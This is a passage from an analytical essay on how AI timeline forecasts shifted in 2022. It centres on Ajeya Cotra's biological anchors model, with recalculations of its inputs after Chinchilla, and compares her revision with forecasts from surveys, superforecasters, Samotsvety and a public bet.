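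News could also have affected the reasons classed here as rethinking. The GPT-N anchor became more salient to her during two years in which language models kept improving. The argument for a lower bar relies on coding models, which were more natural to imagine in 2022 than in early 2020, when she was writing her report. Notes showing that she already used the lower bar before April 2022 would rule out the spring papers as the prompt for it, but not earlier results such as GPT-3 or Codex.

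In hindsight, Cotra's largest error was her estimate of algorithmic progress, which she did not directly correct. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her forecasts of spending and of computation per dollar were fairly close, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had assumed. She had warned Filan that this was her worst estimate apart from the anchors themselves. In August 2022, readers asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every two and a half years, and one cited a measured doubling time of 16 months for image classifiers. Her argument about investment implied faster progress, but she had moved her forecast earlier mostly for other reasons.

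### When she changed her mind

On 3 August 2022, Stein-Perlman (2022) posted *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Stein-Perlman left the word "median" out of the title so that it would fit on one line of the front page. A reader worried that people would now think they were safe until 2040, and suggested adding the 15% chance of TAI by 2030.

But Cotra published the number in August partly because a couple of people had asked for her views, so that date doesn't show when she changed her mind. Her earlier public statements narrow it down. In January 2021 she gave a median of 2055. In the interview that Filan released on 28 May 2021, she said "about 2050", rounded from the model's 2053. The five-year difference between these answers is probably noise, given how much she said her views moved from day to day.

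So her forecast did not visibly shorten in the first eight months after she released the draft. The ten-year change seems to have happened in the fourteen months between the interview and the August post. That period includes all of the crowd's April fall, but also ten months before Chinchilla. If her median had moved at a steady pace, it would already have been about 2043 when DeepMind published the paper. If it stayed near 2050 until the spring, most of the change came afterwards, which would be hard to reconcile with her description of it as gradual.

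### The biases she named

Cotra thought she might be updating too slowly. A large change would make people doubt how reasonable she had been in 2020, and if her old date turned out to be right, she would get credit for keeping it. These incentives would make her new median too late.

Other pressures pushed her toward shorter timelines. Most of her friends and colleagues already felt that TAI was close, and for many of them this belief helped to justify devoting their careers to AI risk. Shorter timelines also made her own career choices look better. For two years, people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short, although she thought most economists and machine-learning researchers would have called them too short. She admitted that she had been less curious about their objections than she should have been. She also spent most of her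 time imagining worlds in which AI progressed quickly.

Cotra still disagreed with her friends on some points. She rejected the idea that AI would suddenly become general by stumbling on some deep core of intelligence, and she gave only about a 15% chance that training TAI would cost less than $10 billion. Even so, she suspected her new median might be close to the middle of the range in her social circle, or still a little later.

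The people who gave Cotra the arguments could also have put social pressure on her. She thanked Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, for three of her four most important reasons. She also discussed the lower bar with Paul Christiano, and short-horizon training with Daniel Kokotajlo, who already expected TAI much sooner than she did. Good arguments and a wish to agree with her friends would both have moved her median towards theirs, so the move does not show which had more influence.

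One reader of the post noticed that Cotra, Yudkowsky's colleagues and Metaculus users tended to arrive at quite similar median years, even though they gave very different arguments about timelines. He found all of their arguments inconclusive and warned that everyone could be wrong at once.

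## What the compute model says when the 2022 results are put into it

Cotra published no new curve for the biological anchors model in 2022, but its formula is simple enough that one can estimate by hand how new inputs would change the forecast. Chinchilla makes the model's date later, although people cited it that spring as a reason for the crowd's earlier date. PaLM and Gato barely affect the calculation.

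### From a brain to a training run

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculated the computation for one training run by multiplying three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the finished model does in one subjective second, meaning a second of experience at human speed. H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds. The term in brackets is the number of training examples, which grows with P, the number of parameters.

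To estimate F, Cotra first assumed that a human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. She multiplied this by ten because she judged that 2020 network designs used computation less efficiently than brains do.

Cotra then estimated P from F. Existing networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. A model working at human speed might process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, since people read about four words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so P could be between 10^13 and 10^17. She chose a ratio of about 30, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

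Her central estimate for the number of examples was 1,700 × P^0.8. She based the exponent largely on work by Kaplan and colleagues, whose advice Chinchilla later overturned. With that exponent, a model ten times as large needs only 6.3 times as many examples.

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought any value from one second to several years was plausible. The argument for years is that natural selection, which shaped the human ability to learn quickly, got feedback once a generation. But H could be as short as seconds if developers find shortcuts, such as having a person approve or reject each small step of a long task, or having a model build long arguments out of short ones. OpenAI's program for the video game *Dota* learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. Cotra split the range into three bands, with medians of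 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and about one year.

With the shortest of these horizons, the central values give

10^16 × 32 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

Cotra reported a median of only about 10^31 for this case. She multiplied whole probability distributions, and if these are lopsided, the median of the product can differ from the product of the medians. Most of the gap seems to come from the amount of data. A reader of her 2022 post put the report's median at 22 trillion examples, while the formula's central values give about 650 trillion. Using 22 trillion brings the total down to 7 × 10^30.

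These three cases are the neural network anchors. Cotra added three others, based on the genome, a human childhood and the whole of evolution.

| Anchor | Median FLOP needed in 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation by one brain while growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome (as many parameters as the genome has bytes) | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 45%, shared with the long horizon |
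| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | See above |
| Computation by all animals' nervous systems during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | 10% |

The first three rows add up to 35%. Cotra considered the medium horizon the most likely of all the anchors, so it must have at least half of the shared 45%. The running total therefore passes 50% in that row, and the medium-horizon estimate largely determines the model's median.

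### From FLOP to a year

At Cotra's original 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the medium-horizon training run would have cost 3 × 10^17 dollars, thousands of times the annual output of the world economy. It becomes affordable in the first year when

(dollars the biggest spender will pay) × (FLOP per dollar) ≥ (FLOP needed in 2020) ÷ (algorithmic gain since 2020).

All three of the quantities that change over time help to close the gap. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years. She expected better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. For a rough calculation, take 2.5 years for both, and suppose that spending doubles every two years. The affordable amount of effective computation then doubles

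1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 1.3 times a year,

which means it grows about 2.5-fold annually. A correction that multiplies or divides the requirement by some factor moves the date by log₂(factor) ÷ 1.3 years.

None of these trends can continue forever. Companies will eventually run out of money to keep doubling their spending, and Cotra capped the total gain from algorithms at two to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten), depending on the anchor. Once one trend stops, the same correction moves the forecast date by more years. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* also calls it too optimistic to expect compute prices to keep halving every 2.5 years for half a century. If that is right, the forecast date is later, and each correction moves it by more years.

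### Three changes

**More data for a given size.** Hoffmann and colleagues found that the number of training tokens should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so Cotra's exponent of 0.8 becomes 1. Assume that the old and new rules agree for a model of GPT-3's size, 175 billion parameters. For a model with 10^14 parameters, the new rule then requires more data by a factor of

(10^14 ÷ 1.75 × 10^11)^0.2 ≈ 3.6.

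For Cotra's central size of 3 × 10^14 parameters, the factor is 4.4.

Assuming that the rules agree at GPT-3's size understates how far Cotra's formula falls below Chinchilla's ratio. At that size, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion examples, while Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives 3.5 trillion. Applying that ratio at every size raises the factor to 7.4 at 10^14 parameters and 9.2 at 3 × 10^14. But this treats one token as one training example, which is reasonable for a language model and much less so for a model that gets feedback once a day.

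Cotra's correction lowers the 2020 price of computation by a factor of 9.4 (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5). Hardware improvement alone would take about eight years to produce a gain that large. With algorithms improving and spending rising too, it takes two and a half years, which is the better estimate of how much earlier the correction moves the date while all three trends continue.

If the horizon H falls from 32 seconds to 1, the computation needed falls 32-fold. Cotra's "GPT-N" anchor does roughly this, since it estimates the computation for TAI as if TAI were a brain-sized language model.

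| Change | Effect on the cost | Shift while all three trends continue | Shift if spending stops rising | Shift if only hardware improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data grows with P | 3.6 times higher | 1.4 years later | 2.3 years later | 4.6 years later |
| Hardware correction | 9.4 times lower | 2.5 years earlier | 4 years earlier | 8 years earlier |
| Horizon of 1 second | 32 times lower | 3.8 years earlier | 6.3 years earlier | 12.5 years earlier |

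The right-hand columns matter because the model limits how far algorithms can improve. For the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two years, up to a thousandfold reduction. Ten halvings reach that limit, so at a steady pace the algorithmic gains would end by 2040. Around the model's median of 2052, most of the remaining progress has to come from hardware.

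The shifts in the table apply to a single anchor, and the three changes don't all affect the same anchors. The hardware correction makes every training run cheaper, so it moves the whole curve. The data correction applies to the three neural network anchors but not to the childhood and evolution anchors, for which Cotra didn't estimate a parameter count. If the two rules give the same result at GPT-3's size, the data correction works in the opposite direction on the genome anchor, because the genome has far fewer bytes than GPT-3 has parameters.

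The shorter horizon reduces the computation required only for the short-horizon anchor, which has 20% of the weight and already lies below the median. Lowering it further makes very early dates more likely but barely moves the median. For the median to move much, some weight has to shift from the longer horizons to the short one. This can have a large effect because the medium-horizon run needs about 100,000 times as much computation as a one-second run, a difference of nearly 17 doublings, or about 13 years. Shifting part of the weight would move the median by part of that difference. Costa's variant of the model, which added a scaled-up GPT-3 as a hypothesis, moved the median by 12 years.

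The model can produce most of Cotra's ten-year change, but mainly through the weight she gave to short horizons, which the spring papers did not measure. The one number she could take directly from those papers, Chinchilla's exponent, offsets part of her hardware correction. Using the full ratio of 20 tokens per parameter at her central model size offsets almost all of that correction for the neural network anchors (9.2 against 9.4).

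### Does Chinchilla make the date later?

DeepMind had found a way to get better performance from the same amount of compute. It seems implausible that a more efficient training method could delay progress, because developers can still train as they did before. Knowing about the new method therefore can't increase the compute needed to reach any level of performance.

That objection is correct if performance is held fixed, but Cotra's formula fixes the size of the model. It starts from a network about as big as a brain and then estimates how much training a network of that size needs. After Chinchilla, reaching Gopher's level of performance took less compute. But under the new rule, a network of Gopher's size, 280 billion parameters, should be trained on 5.6 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion, which takes almost nineteen times as much compute.

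A model's effect on the economy depends on its performance. Cotra used size only because nobody knows how to calculate the performance needed for TAI, and the brain is the only available example of a system that performs that well. The dispute is therefore about what can be inferred from a brain's size about the size an artificial model would need.

One reader of her 2022 post argued that brain size is a weaker guide to how large an artificial network must be than she had assumed. An animal can't easily double its training data, because it would have to live twice as long or take in information twice as fast. Animals may therefore have evolved much larger brains than they would need if data were easier to get. If so, an artificial network with plenty of data could match a person at a fraction of the brain's size.

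A network only 1.9 times smaller would cancel a 3.6-fold increase in training compute. Under the new rule, training compute grows with the square of the model's size, because a model twice as big does twice the work on each example and needs twice as many examples. For comparison, Chinchilla beat a network four times its size, and Cotra's range for P spans four orders of magnitude.

Another reader rejected the inference from Chinchilla to brains. He thought the total amount of search is what matters, roughly model size multiplied by training length, and that trading one for the other changes little. The larger network also learns faster from each new piece of data. He thought this speed is most of what distinguishes a very intelligent person, and that developers can add computation far more easily than good data. He also thought it dangerous to generalise from one kind of network trained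 on unsorted internet text, when people learn from a carefully ordered curriculum and need perhaps a hundredth as much language.

A third participant drew the opposite conclusion from evolution. If brains are already partly trained at birth, then evolution was the training run, and brains are small for the enormous amount of data it used. The argument for a much smaller artificial network would then fail. The second reader replied that the genome holds far too little information to store much training. They did not settle the question, and the Chinchilla results don't settle it either, because Hoffmann and colleagues experimented on language models.

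The model has a term for algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Chinchilla should change that term as well as the exponent. Updating only the exponent raises the estimated training requirement but omits the efficiency gain. If only the algorithmic progress term is updated, the forecast still assumes that the original estimate of a brain-sized network's training needs was right. Chinchilla's net effect on the date is probably small and does not by itself justify a date ten years earlier. Its direction depends on how far one is willing to shrink the network.

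The formula also doesn't account for the possibility that data could run out before money does. The reader who quoted 22 trillion examples compared that number with an estimated 3.2 trillion tokens of publicly available text. A larger exponent makes the shortage worse. Developers could respond by training on recordings and video, or by using more computation and less data than the best ratio calls for. The second option raises the cost again.

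### Why PaLM and Gato hardly enter

The formula does not include test scores, so how well PaLM explained jokes did not by itself change F, H, K, P or the price of a chip. An impressive result can affect the date only if somebody decides that it changes one of the inputs, and Cotra described a few ways that could happen.

The most mechanical effect of the 2022 results on the model works against early dates. Cotra thought that companies would already have found any way to build TAI with little computation, so she gave practically no probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP, the amount DeepMind had used for AlphaStar, its *StarCraft* program. She also reduced the probability of requirements between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions for larger requirements. These adjustments removed about 30% of the probability from the childhood anchor and about 10% from the short-horizon anchor.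 PaLM used dozens of times as much computation as AlphaStar and did not transform the economy. By the same reasoning, it should have raised the lower limit and made the forecast date very slightly later, however good its answers were.

A second way is to compare networks with animals. Cotra noted that her framework predicted the models of 2020 to be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which she thought was not obviously wrong. PaLM has 540 billion parameters, about half the trillion synapses she attributed to a mouse. If PaLM seemed far more capable than an animal with half a mouse's synapses, one could conclude that artificial networks use their parameters better than she had assumed, and lower F. But nobody knows how well a mouse's brain would handle language if it had evolved for that, so the comparison depends almost entirely on personal judgment.

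Skills that models lack can matter too. Cotra applied her formula to a program that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a one-hour horizon, 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, which gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. The program would have had little use, so it was unsurprising that nobody had spent that much on one.

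Under the genome anchor, however, a similar program would have cost only a couple of million dollars. Cotra counted the absence of such a program as substantial evidence against that anchor, which is one reason she gave it a weight of only 10%.

Gato's failure to learn new games quickly is much less informative, even though the result moved the crowd's date by at least three years. Gato cost an estimated $49,000, about 1/4,000 of what the main formula requires and well under a tenth of what the genome version requires, so the model would have predicted the failure under either assumption. A success at that cost would have been informative, because it would have supported a shorter horizon or a smaller network.

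This is partly a strength, because the date does not depend on how striking a demonstration looks. It also means that someone whose views shifted after reading the PaLM paper had to express the shift by changing an input that the paper didn't measure, such as the weight on short horizons. An outside reader can't tell whether such a change came from the paper's results or from a better argument.

### The error that mattered most

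In 2026, Scott Alexander revisited the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thought Cotra had been right about the hard parts: AI had improved mainly because companies used more computation, the improvement was fairly smooth, and her unusual anchors had given a plausible target. He blamed the late date mostly on her figure of 30% a year for algorithmic progress, compared with 200% in Epoch AI's later data.

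Her estimate came mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of between two and three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She argued that researchers could aim directly at a narrow image benchmark but not at transformative AI, which might also need progress on several problems at once.

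That caution explains only part of the error. Halving every 16 months equals 68% a year, so even the paper's own figure would have been far below 200%. Alexander attributes the rest of the error to the choice of task. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements.

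Cotra had also left out the length of training runs, which companies extended. According to Alexander, she and Tom Davidson expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6-fold figure looks too high for Cotra's forecast. Alexander describes the model as crossing about twelve orders of magnitude, which at 3.6-fold a year would take under 22 years and end in about 2042. At the 2.5-fold growth calculated above, it would take about thirty years and end in 2050, much closer to Cotra's 2052.

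The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what a corrected model would have shown:

| Yearly growth in effective computation | Basis | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Assumptions close to Cotra's | 30 | 2050 |
| 5.6-fold | Only algorithmic progress corrected, to 200% | 16 | 2036 |
| 10.7-fold | All of Epoch AI's growth rates | 12 | 2032 |

These dates assume steady growth and no limit on algorithmic gains. Cotra limits those gains to a thousandfold for the medium-horizon anchor, and algorithms improving by 200% a year would reach that limit in a little over six years. Dates in the late 2020s and 2030s would still become more likely, but the date for an anchor that became affordable only after 2040 would hardly change. The single parameter that Alexander calls wrong is therefore two parameters, how fast algorithms improve and how much they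 can improve in total.

Alexander's own corrected date is 2030. He writes that John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's 2023 model gives this date with Epoch AI's numbers. Davidson's model started from Cotra's and added AI systems that speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

Crox's growth rates alone moved the forecast for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, though he admitted that this figure was hard to support with data. Combined with Davidson's assumptions about how much more computation full automation would take, this estimate lowered the computation required from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. With both changes, his central date was late 2028, and his average over several scenarios was 2030.

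Alexander concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the model very close to the forecasts of 2026. It seems fairer to say that the correction would have put the model's forecast in the mid-2030s, which is still far better than 2052. Nobody could have made the full correction in August 2022, since it relies on data up to 2025 and on systems that did not exist yet.

Cotra used single values for the speed of hardware and algorithmic progress, though the model could have used ranges. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who examined the model about two years after its release, thought this made it overconfident and guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. Her curve gave less than a 10% chance to a date of 2030 or earlier.

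The horizon anchors mattered less than critics had expected in 2020. Alexander found that the model gives nearly the same date with only the medium-horizon anchor. He also thinks AI progress since then has ruled out a horizon of seconds, because systems that can handle tasks lasting seconds or even hours have not transformed the economy. This argument is less convincing because he measures how long a task takes a person, whereas H is how long a model must wait for feedback during training. A model that learned one word at a time may still manage a task that takes a person several hours, which was Cotra's argument for short horizons.

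David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the retrospective, found a problem with the model's starting point that was new to Alexander, who passed it on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had judged how far AI designs fall short of the brain by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, yet the model treats the result as the state of algorithms in 2020 and subtracts later progress from it. If the starting point belongs to no particular year, the whole curve could shift earlier or later. If algorithms improve by 200% a year, a five-year error in the starting date changes the compute requirement 243-fold.

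Because the model has so many adjustable inputs, people could also have used it to justify a date they already believed. Kokotajlo later recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each input to what he thought was more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky thought this showed that people start with an intuition and then choose parameters to match it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people often fit models to what they already think.

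Another reader raised a similar suspicion with Alexander, that if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander answered that the study she used was the only one of its kind available, and that even rounding its figure up would have left the date far too late. The reader replied that in 2022 Cotra had shortened her forecast by ten years without directly changing the algorithmic progress parameter. The model must therefore have had room elsewhere for a much earlier date, and the three changes worked out above show where most of that room was.

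## Other forecasters who saw the same results

Two large groups that gave forecasts in the summer and autumn of 2022 put advanced AI at about 2060. This suggests that the results from that spring were not strong enough to make every informed person forecast an earlier date. Some forecasters published earlier dates, mostly after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November.

### Machine-learning researchers

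AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed machine-learning researchers between 12 June and 3 August 2022. All of the year's seven results except Minerva were public when the survey opened. According to the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. It received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17%.

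The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which AI Impacts defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimated when HLMI would be feasible, not when companies would adopt it, assuming that science continued without major disruption. AI Impacts fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2059, compared with 2061 in an almost identical 2016 survey.

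AI Impacts described this as a timeline about eight years shorter, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years had passed between the two forecasts, and the predicted date had moved only two years earlier.

This surprised some people on LessWrong. In April, a sceptic commenting on the anonymous post *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) had cited the 2016 survey, which gave a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by about 2060. Another commenter replied that the survey was out of date. He expected that more researchers would predict 2024 in a new survey, and that the median would "certainly" be before 2060.

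After AI Impacts published its results in August, someone who had upvoted that prediction wrote that it was "mostly wrong". He still thought the researchers were mistaken, but said it mattered that people like him had failed to anticipate their opinions. Taken literally, the part of the prediction about the median came true by one year, but the other part was wrong because the researchers' 10% date had moved later, to 2029.

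The survey's headline date depends heavily on how AI Impacts phrased the question. It asked some respondents for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and others for the probability of HLMI by a given year. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported a combined forecast of 29 years from the first group and 46 from the second.

An even larger difference appeared when AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks. Some respondents first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and then said when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives their 50% date as 2164. The equivalent date in 2016 was 2138, according to Alexander's comparison of AI forecasts, *Through a Glass Darkly*. The researchers' date for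 all occupations therefore moved 26 years later over six years, while their date for all tasks moved two years earlier.

The respondents may also not have followed the news outside their own specialities. AI Impacts asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, and kept some that AI had already reached so that the questions would match those of 2016. The program Pluribus beat leading poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 didn't expect an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. Alexander and his judges concluded that ChatGPT reached five more milestones within months of the survey. Respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years.

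Alexander suspected that many survey respondents had no detailed view and gave whatever number of years sounded reasonable. Someone who always says "six years" will give a date that moves one year later for every year that passes. The median milestone date moved three years later between the surveys, about half as much as it would have if everyone had answered this way.

The forecast dates for some of the hardest milestones moved the other way. The date for matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved up from 2051 to 2027, and the date for proving publishable theorems moved up from 2066 to 2037. Researchers had evidently changed their minds about some abilities, but these changes cover six years of progress, so nobody can tell how much was due to the 2022 papers.

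A survey of the same people before and after April would help. AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or a similar one from 2019, but its results summary contains no such comparison. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues published the 2019 survey in June 2022, in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), but the answers are three years older than Chinchilla. Their survey also defined HLMI differently, as machines that can together perform almost all economically relevant tasks.

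The researchers' date fell sharply only in the next survey, in autumn 2023. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers from six publication venues and found a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Their recalculated figure for 2022 was 2060, so the date moved 13 years earlier in one year, after moving only one year in the previous six. The date for automating all occupations moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Neither the four added venues nor the question wording seemed to explain the change. People asked for probabilities still gave later dates than people asked for years, but even their wait of 34 years was shorter than the 37 years for both groups combined in 2022.

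ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. Most researchers may have responded to these systems, which they could use, rather than to the earlier papers, or the papers may have taken more than a few months to affect their views. Either possibility would weaken the claim that the April papers made a ten-year change unavoidable.

### The tournament's superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for four months, until 31 October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some on AI and others on subjects such as nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams, had to explain their forecasts in writing, and could win prizes for good explanations, so they had a much stronger incentive than the survey's respondents to look at the evidence.

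Superforecasters and experts forecast when a single publicly known system would pass three of the strong AGI question's four tests (all but assembling the model car) and learn to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. Only about 33 of the 80 superforecasters answered, and their median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The median was 2046 both for the experts and for the nine AI specialists among them.

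This is the closest available comparison with Metaculus. Hadshar judged the tournament's criteria harder than those of the weak AGI question and easier than those of the strong one. On the day the tournament closed, the Metaculus medians for those questions were 2028 and 2040. The Metaculus date for the tournament's system should therefore have been between them, at least twenty years before the superforecasters' date, and differences in definition cannot explain that gap.

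Ignorance of the papers doesn't explain the disagreement well either, because at least some of these people knew much of the same evidence and interpreted it differently. When some participants argued that generalisation was hard, others answered that Gato generalised impressively. The superforecasters also knew that Metaculus users expected AI sooner, and some attributed this to an optimistic bias on the site.

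But nobody recorded what the same superforecasters believed in March 2022. They might have said 2080 then and later moved to 2060, or said 2060 all along. The organisers found that the spread of individual superforecasters' medians for this question shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI specialists grew by 35%, but neither figure shows whether forecasts moved earlier or later.

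Hadshar also lists Cotra's 2040 beside these dates, but Cotra was forecasting a different event, TAI. The superforecasters answered separate questions about events more like TAI when the organisers surveyed participants again between November 2022 and February 2023, without rewards for accuracy. They gave a 13% chance by 2070 of AI that could cheaply substitute for all human labour or transform the world as much. They gave only a 3.8% chance of AI raising world economic growth above 15% in a single year by 2070. Cotra originally measured TAI by growth of about 30%, and in August 2022 she gave TAI a 60% chance by 2050.

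These answers should not carry much weight individually, because some contradict each other. The superforecasters gave about a 3% chance that growth would exceed 15% by 2100 for any reason, but a higher chance that AI would cause such growth by 2070. Even so, they were far more sceptical than Cotra about growth, and correcting an inconsistency of a few percentage points would not close the gap.

### Samotsvety

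Samotsvety, the forecasting group that Steinhardt had paid to make a separate set of benchmark forecasts, published its own AGI forecasts in September 2022. It used a definition from a charitable funder, the FTX Foundation, that included AI that transforms the world as profoundly as cheap substitutes for all human labour would. Samotsvety (2022) gave a 32% chance of this within twenty years and a 73% chance by 2100. To get these figures, the group dropped the highest and lowest of eleven forecasts and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. The individual forecasts for the next twenty years ranged from 10% to 70%.

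When the group met to forecast again on 21 January 2023, it gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2023). The eight forecasters' dates for a 50% chance averaged 2041 and ranged from 2034 to 2060. In four months, the date by which the group gave roughly a one in three chance of AGI had moved from 2042 to 2030.

Much of this could come from a new definition. In January, AGI meant a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts. Such a system might exist years before it transformed the economy. Samotsvety said its views had also changed. Its members had spent more time on the arguments and had begun to think about AI progress year by year, relying less on general formulas for how often new things happen. They had also used the latest systems and seen other people build applications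 on them. The group did not mention Chinchilla, PaLM or Gato.

The group's good record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year, so it is only limited evidence of how well the group can forecast 2041. Its September forecast is still useful to compare with Cotra's. Five months after PaLM, the group gave AGI only about a one in three chance by 2042, while Cotra had just put TAI at 50% by 2040.

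### A bet against short timelines

On 9 April 2022, when the Metaculus date was already moving earlier, the sceptics Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet against the fire alarm post's author and anyone who agreed with the post. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed seven milestones. The bet was that no more than one would happen by a given date. They offered even odds for 1 January 2026. For 1 January 2030, the other side had to stake three dollars for every dollar Barnett and Besiroglu staked.

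| Milestone | Barnett's later view of it |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | Scores were already rising towards this |
| A training run of over 10^30 FLOP, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion | Likely if spending on computation kept growing |
| Over 90% on MATH, without a calculator | Most of the problems are routine |
| Over 80% on a set of competition programming problems, at the first attempt | Wrong programs could pass the tests |
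| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than he had heard |
| A robot that washes and puts away dishes reliably at human speed | Still a fair test |
| A self-driving Tesla with under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not a very long distance |

Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on 2030.

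Few people took the bet, but critics gave good reasons why someone who believed in short timelines might have declined it. The fire alarm post had claimed only a probability above 30%, whereas the bet made sense only for someone who gave two or more milestones at least a 50% chance by 2026, or 75% by 2030. Someone who expected AI to end the world would also have little use for winnings in 2030. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so people who thought AGI might be close should find them very likely. That is fair for the mathematics and programming tests, but less so for the dishwashing milestone, because an AI might be dangerous without ever learning to wash dishes.

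The bet is more useful as a record of how Barnett changed his mind. After Minerva's result on MATH, he gave himself a 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet and a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet, which was the break-even point for the 2030 bet. But he moved his median date for AGI by only a few years. He had downloaded the MATH problems and found many of them simple, and he noted that the old record of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. He concluded that the test was easier than he had thought, not that language models had become surprisingly good at mathematics. His opponent thought he should have moved further, because the result also showed abilities that existing models already had.

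Barnett made a larger change in December 2022, when *Updating my AI timelines* gave a median of 2047 for TAI, defined by economic growth above 30% a year. He later said that his previous date for AI that radically transforms human life had been about 2070. His first reason for the change was that using language models, including ChatGPT, had convinced him that long chains of reasoning were less of an obstacle than he had believed. He attributed this to his own earlier ignorance, not to major new abilities in ChatGPT. He had also built his own forecasting model, which gave 2037, and concluded that he had underestimated how much companies might gain from spending more on training.

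Another of his reasons was that almost everyone else was moving to earlier dates. He said he had allowed for a bandwagon effect, but he still treated other people's changes as evidence, which is how an information cascade spreads.

Barnett conceded the bet in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December. They had clearly been too pessimistic about benchmarks, but this did not show when AI would transform the economy. A later reader noted that AI had passed all the benchmark and mathematics milestones but not the two involving robots and cars.

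### How much the comparison can bear

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Event | 50% date | Earlier date for the same event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | June to August 2022 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2059 | 2061 (in 2016) |
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | One system passes four hard tests | 2060 | None |
| Samotsvety | September 2022 | AI transforms the world like full automation | After 2042 | None |
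| Samotsvety | January 2023 | AI passes a hard Turing test | 2041 | None |
| Barnett | December 2022 | Growth above 30% a year | 2047 | About 2070 |

The researchers' and superforecasters' forecasts make it hard to argue that the spring papers alone were enough to require a much earlier date. The papers may still have deserved some response, since both groups may have been too slow to change their forecasts. There is good reason to suspect this of the researchers, who made errors about milestones that AI had already reached.

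The five dates in the table also answer different questions. Depending on how AGI is defined, one person can give dates more than twenty years apart. Barnett said that over two years his date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, while his date for one that radically transforms human life was still 2047.

How the forecasters were selected also matters. Metaculus users chose to answer a question about AI, while AI Impacts invited a random selection of conference authors, whether or not they cared about forecasting. The member of Samotsvety who published its 2022 figures gave little weight to either source. He guessed that fewer than a fifth of the Metaculus users forecasting AI had studied the subject in any depth, and thought most AI experts did not see long-range forecasting as their job.

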